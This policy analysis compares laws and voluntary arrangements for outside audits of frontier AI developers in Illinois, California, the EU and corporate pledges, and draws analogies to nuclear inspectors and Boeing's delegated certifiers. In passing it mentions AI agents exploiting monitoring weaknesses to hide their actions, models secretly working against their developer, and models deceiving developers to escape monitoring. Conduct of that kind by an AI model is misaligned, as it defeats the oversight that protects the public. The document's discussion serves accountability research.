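A court can award the hospital damages only after a model has broken in. Legislators can require outside scrutiny beforehand and prevent a developer from ending it because it dislikes the findings. Without such a law, Brook depends on Halden's invitation, which Halden need not renew, and unless their contract says otherwise, Brook's findings go only to Halden.

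If Halden publicly pledges to admit evaluators, shutting them out becomes more embarrassing, but Halden still decides what "access" means and can narrow it later. If a law requires access, Halden can't end that access on its own, although legislators can repeal the law and officials can fail to enforce it. A law can also require that the findings go to someone with the power to act on them.

Official access can also be cut back or cancelled. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for government review of powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, and that the signed version cut this to 30 after industry objected. A president can cancel such an order without Congress, as Trump did with his predecessor's order 17 months earlier.

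### The American and European rules

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. California passed two laws in September. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a register of AI auditors, and *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets the state recognise expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint experts to evaluate a general-purpose model. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to using outside evaluators.

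| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU AI Act, Article 92 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | A firm with demonstrated competence and experience of engaging frontier-safety experts | A registered auditor whose team has the necessary skills | An auditor the state designates as expert | Experts with current knowledge and no ties to AI providers | Evaluators with relevant expertise and adequate security |
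| Who chooses and pays | The developer | Normally the audited company | The assessed company may pay market rates | The Commission | The developer chooses |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | None guaranteed | None guaranteed | The model, including source code | Appropriate to the test |
| Conflicts of interest | No financial interest in either direction; pay can't depend on results | No auditing one's own work; a 12-month gap for some former employees | No operational dependence; pay can't depend on results | Independence from all AI providers | Independence from the developer |
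| Confidentiality | The developer may restrict notes and copies | No general rule | The auditor may redact its yearly report | Experts must protect trade secrets | The evaluator must protect commercial secrets |
| Who gets the findings | The developer, which sends a redacted copy to the state and publishes it | The audited company | The state gets a yearly report on methods, not on each audit | The Commission | The EU's AI Office, through the developer |
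| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General | Loss of designation | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own |
| Start | January 2028 | January 2029 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Fines possible since August 2026 | July 2025 |

Illinois mostly places duties on the developer, while California mostly places them on the auditor. So an auditor in California can lose its registration for bad work, even though no developer has to hire it.

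### What an Illinois audit can find

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An outside auditor checks once a year whether each company has done so.

The developer writes the framework, which limits what the audit can reveal. Suppose Halden promises to commission biological-weapons tests only once a model crosses a very high threshold, and its new model falls just short. Brook could correctly report full compliance even though nobody outside Halden had tested the model. The Act requires the framework to cover subjects such as the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, but lets Halden set most of the standards.

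Brook has a stronger right of access than most invited evaluators. Halden must give Brook everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of Halden's published documents. Brook must also assess Halden's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors follow the framework. Brook could therefore use Halden's records to examine a labelling vendor or a test environment, even though the vendor itself has no duties to the auditor under the audit provision.

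But Halden may forbid Brook to copy, keep or remove materials, and may restrict its note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but they can leave Brook without the working papers an inspector would later need to check its work. The two firms could keep a complete file on Halden's premises, with a hash held elsewhere, but the Act doesn't require this.

The auditor's channel to the state is even weaker. Brook gives its report to Halden, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask to see the report, the Act again gives them access "with redactions", though it exempts unredacted reports from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. Halden must describe and justify its redactions and keep the full text. The Attorney General could probably demand that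 text in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect concealment. The audit provision gives Brook no express right to warn officials itself.

Most of the accidents of 2026 also would not clearly have triggered the Act's separate duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The Act also covers catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

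Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million, rising to $3 million, and notes that only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and negligible for the largest developers. Wilson Sonsini adds that the Act expressly bars private parties from suing under it, so a hospital would still have to rely on ordinary negligence claims.

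A federal law could take over part of this system. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois will designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, including on audits, and developers could then satisfy the state's rules by complying with the federal ones. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers. Licensing would address a weakness in Illinois's law, which lets the company under audit initially decide whether its auditor is competent. Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea.

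### Auditors without a right to audit

From 2029, anyone who offers or performs a "covered AI audit" in California must register. Covered audits assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can write malware might fall outside that definition, so the requirement could leave out much of what METR and Irregular do.

A registered auditor must keep the evidence behind its conclusions for ten years and report any important gaps in its access. Both duties would help an inspector, but they may conflict with a developer's wish to keep every document on its own premises, since California gives the auditor no right to take copies.

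Registration proves little about an auditor's competence. An auditor lists its methods and any accreditations, and the state publishes them with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. The law provides for investigations after someone reports misconduct, but not for routine inspections. If a careless report finds no problems, the client may be pleased and nobody else may know enough to complain. The law does at least forbid auditors to punish employees who report violations, and employees are the people most likely to know about a skipped test.

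The legislature also weakened a conflict-of-interest rule before passing the bill. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final text bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and then immediately apply for a job with the client. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards instead, and the state's accountancy board would investigate them.

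SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. The state must publish criteria for designating auditors and procedures for suspending them, including for cybersecurity lapses. That would give officials a reason to ask how Brook stores a dangerous model. But the law expressly doesn't require any developer to hire a designated auditor.

Developers may want an audit anyway because it could help them in a lawsuit. An early version of the bill would have given certified companies a defence against claims for injury. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but it doesn't decide the case. This is a better rule because Halden gets some benefit from hiring a respected auditor, and the hospital can still show that the auditor never looked at the network through which the model escaped.

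### Experts appointed by the European Commission

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, rather than the developer, appoint the expert who evaluates a model. The Commission can set a deadline for access and fine a developer that refuses, up to €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. The experts must be independent of every provider of AI models. They report their findings to the Commission, which can order a developer to reduce a risk or, if necessary, withdraw a model from the European market.

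The Commission can use this power when documents don't settle whether a developer has complied, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation with an alert. The power is better suited to investigating a specific suspicion than to continuous oversight, because Article 92 provides for access to the model but not for evaluators to work on site near the engineers who train it. An expert who receives a model through an interface may never learn, for example, that monitoring was off for three weeks.

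The code of practice covers more routine evaluations. Its signatories agree to have qualified outsiders test a model for each serious risk, but can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They can also proceed without outsiders if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. In that case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. This second exception could matter a great deal because the field has only a few hundred specialists.

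The AI Act still requires a signatory that abandons the code to evaluate models that pose systemic risks, but lets developers do those evaluations themselves. Meta declined to sign the code, so whether it must use outside evaluators in Europe depends on what the Commission demands.

### From the September pledges to the actual terms

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with ongoing access to its staff and records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI used the phrase "editorial independence".

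In the negotiations that followed, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic disputed that it sought such control in all its discussions, but said it kept the right to approve reports from firms that were new to it. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports.

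The companies also worried about evaluators carrying secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would stop anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This is a reasonable precaution, but it would be hard for small organisations to staff. METR would need 24 people to place separate teams of six at four developers, and its entire staff is between 21 and 50.

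Anthropic announced its terms with METR a week later. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR, in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as freely as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

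METR's terms are much better than those of the earlier review, over which Anthropic held a veto. But Anthropic keeps that veto over evaluators in the lowest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, which disclosed the eleven months without biological filters. Anthropic could block publication of SecureBio's review, and has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards. An evaluator that hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason to soften its criticism.

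Anthropic's first embedded evaluator raises a different problem, because it belongs to a firm that has other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. They are right, for the same reason Congress barred auditors from selling certain consulting services to their clients. It is less clear whether the Illinois rule on financial interests would exclude Accenture from conducting a mandatory audit, because the Act doesn't define a financial interest. California's broader rule covers any business relationship that could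 reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's judgement.

### What OpenAI has offered

OpenAI had tried embedding evaluators before its pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. The researchers could read internal code and speak to some technical staff, but worked under escort and on OpenAI's devices.

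OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The findings helped OpenAI, but readers of the summary couldn't check how much had gone wrong or whether the problems remained.

OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are more open. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against OpenAI, and whether the company would notice such behaviour. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

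Under a further condition, Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that monitoring failed for three weeks. If Apollo can find the gap in the logs, it can report the failure. If OpenAI has deleted the logs and refuses to confirm the failure, Apollo can tell readers only that the company declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it gives OpenAI more control over what Apollo can publish when there is little other evidence.

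thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise of access equal to an employee's. That seems correct, because in the first stage of its work Apollo gets only selected models and training checkpoints. Nobody outside the company can easily enforce the promise, because Altman never put its terms in a contract with the public.

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now hesitate to volunteer information to Apollo.

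### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. CNBC quotes its provision that companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because of the word "or", a signatory could hire a firm that reads its safety policies without testing any models, or one that tests a single model without asking how employees use it.

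OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill the accord. They plausibly do, but the accord requires much less than Altman had promised 17 days before it. The companies choose their own auditors, and any signatory can stop cooperating without breaking a law.

Illinois law could make such promises harder to abandon. From 2028, a developer must comply with its published framework, which must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If Anthropic included METR's access and publication rights in that framework, denying METR those rights would violate the Act, and the annual auditor could check whether METR had received them. Anthropic could still change the framework, but it would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days.

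### Nuclear resident inspectors

Anthropic compared METR's presence to that of government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, and that six people can't audit a frontier developer.

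Nuclear power shows that a small team of inspectors can work if it has enough legal and institutional support. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, where they work every day. The plant must give them office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors work for the NRC, which can send specialists to help them and can order a plant to shut down. Federal law also protects nuclear workers from retaliation if they take a safety concern to the NRC. An OpenAI engineer would need the same kind of protection before speaking frankly to Apollo.

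The NRC normally limits an inspector's posting at one plant to seven years, so that friendships and habits don't weaken their judgement. Seven years is also long enough for inspectors to learn how a complicated plant works. METR could use a shorter limit, since AI companies change faster than reactors. If it replaced two of its six people at Anthropic each year, everyone would stay for three years and newcomers would always have experienced colleagues.

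Rotating inspectors doesn't guarantee that they will understand what they see. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but hadn't recognised their importance. The NRC's Inspector General found that the agency had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection largely to reduce the cost to its owner. The inspectors were public employees who didn't depend on the plant for their income, but their agency was still concerned about the plant's finances.

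### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work, because they know the aircraft well and the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check every part. Boeing employees doing this work once reported directly to FAA engineers, but under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, they reported to Boeing managers. By the late 2010s, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

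Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing more than quadrupled how far the software could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser each time it activated. Key FAA engineers didn't know this. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

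The House of Representatives' transportation committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator, a delay Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees with this authority reported undue pressure. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve these employees individually and forbids managers to interfere with their work.

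| | Nuclear resident inspector | Boeing's delegated employee, 2009–2019 | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The NRC | Boeing | METR |
| Who selects them | The NRC | Boeing | Anthropic selected METR |
| Main route for findings | To the NRC, which publishes inspection reports | To Boeing managers, then the FAA | To Anthropic, and to the public with redactions |
| Official power | The NRC can order a shutdown | Could approve work on the FAA's behalf | None |
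| Who can end the arrangement | The NRC or Congress | The FAA | Anthropic |

METR's staff have less divided loyalties than Boeing's did, since Anthropic doesn't employ them or decide their promotions. They also can't approve a model on the government's behalf, so an overly lenient report doesn't remove a legal barrier to release. That would change if a federal law let private auditors certify that a developer had complied. The government would then need enough engineers of its own to recognise a bad certificate.

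Those engineers are hard to keep once private firms do most of the interesting work. An official who only reads summaries will eventually lose the ability to question them, and the best candidates will prefer to work at firms with access to the models. A government that relies on outside auditors could avoid some of these problems by having its own staff join a few audits each year and repeat part of the work. This would cost far less than inspecting every developer and let officials see what the reports leave out.

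### Who oversees government evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) answers to Parliament through a minister, and the National Audit Office can examine how its department spends public money. Citizens can request its records, but it can withhold information that a developer gave in confidence or whose release would damage a company's business. None of this oversight includes routine checks of whether AISI's test networks are safe or its scoring is sound. METR's planned review of AISI's July incident is sensible, but METR would be there by invitation, as it is at developers.

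Britain already has a better model for overseeing secret work. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with a staff of inspectors, examines how the intelligence agencies use surveillance and reports each year to the prime minister, who must lay the report before Parliament. A few technical inspectors with security clearance could oversee AISI in a similar way. They could read test logs, ask who had approved an open internet connection, and publish their findings without the dangerous details.

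The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. Its overseers include the Commerce Secretary, the department's Inspector General, Congress and the GAO. The president can remove an inspector general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them across the government in January 2025. The GAO is less exposed to presidential pressure because it works for Congress.

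CAISI also has conflicting aims. When the Commerce Department renamed and reorganised it in June 2025, its new duties included both evaluating AI systems and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. An evaluator that wants American companies to succeed may find it awkward to publish that one of their models is dangerous. Congress has addressed this kind of conflict before. In 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and created the NRC. In 1996 it removed promoting aviation from the FAA's mission, though the 737 MAX showed that an agency can stay too close to an industry without a formal duty to promote it.

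In the EU, a developer can challenge a fine under the AI Act before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. People who think the Commission's experts were too lenient have no equally direct remedy. They can complain to the European Ombudsman or press the European Parliament to ask questions, but the Ombudsman and Parliament would both need technical advice from someone who doesn't work for the Commission or a developer.
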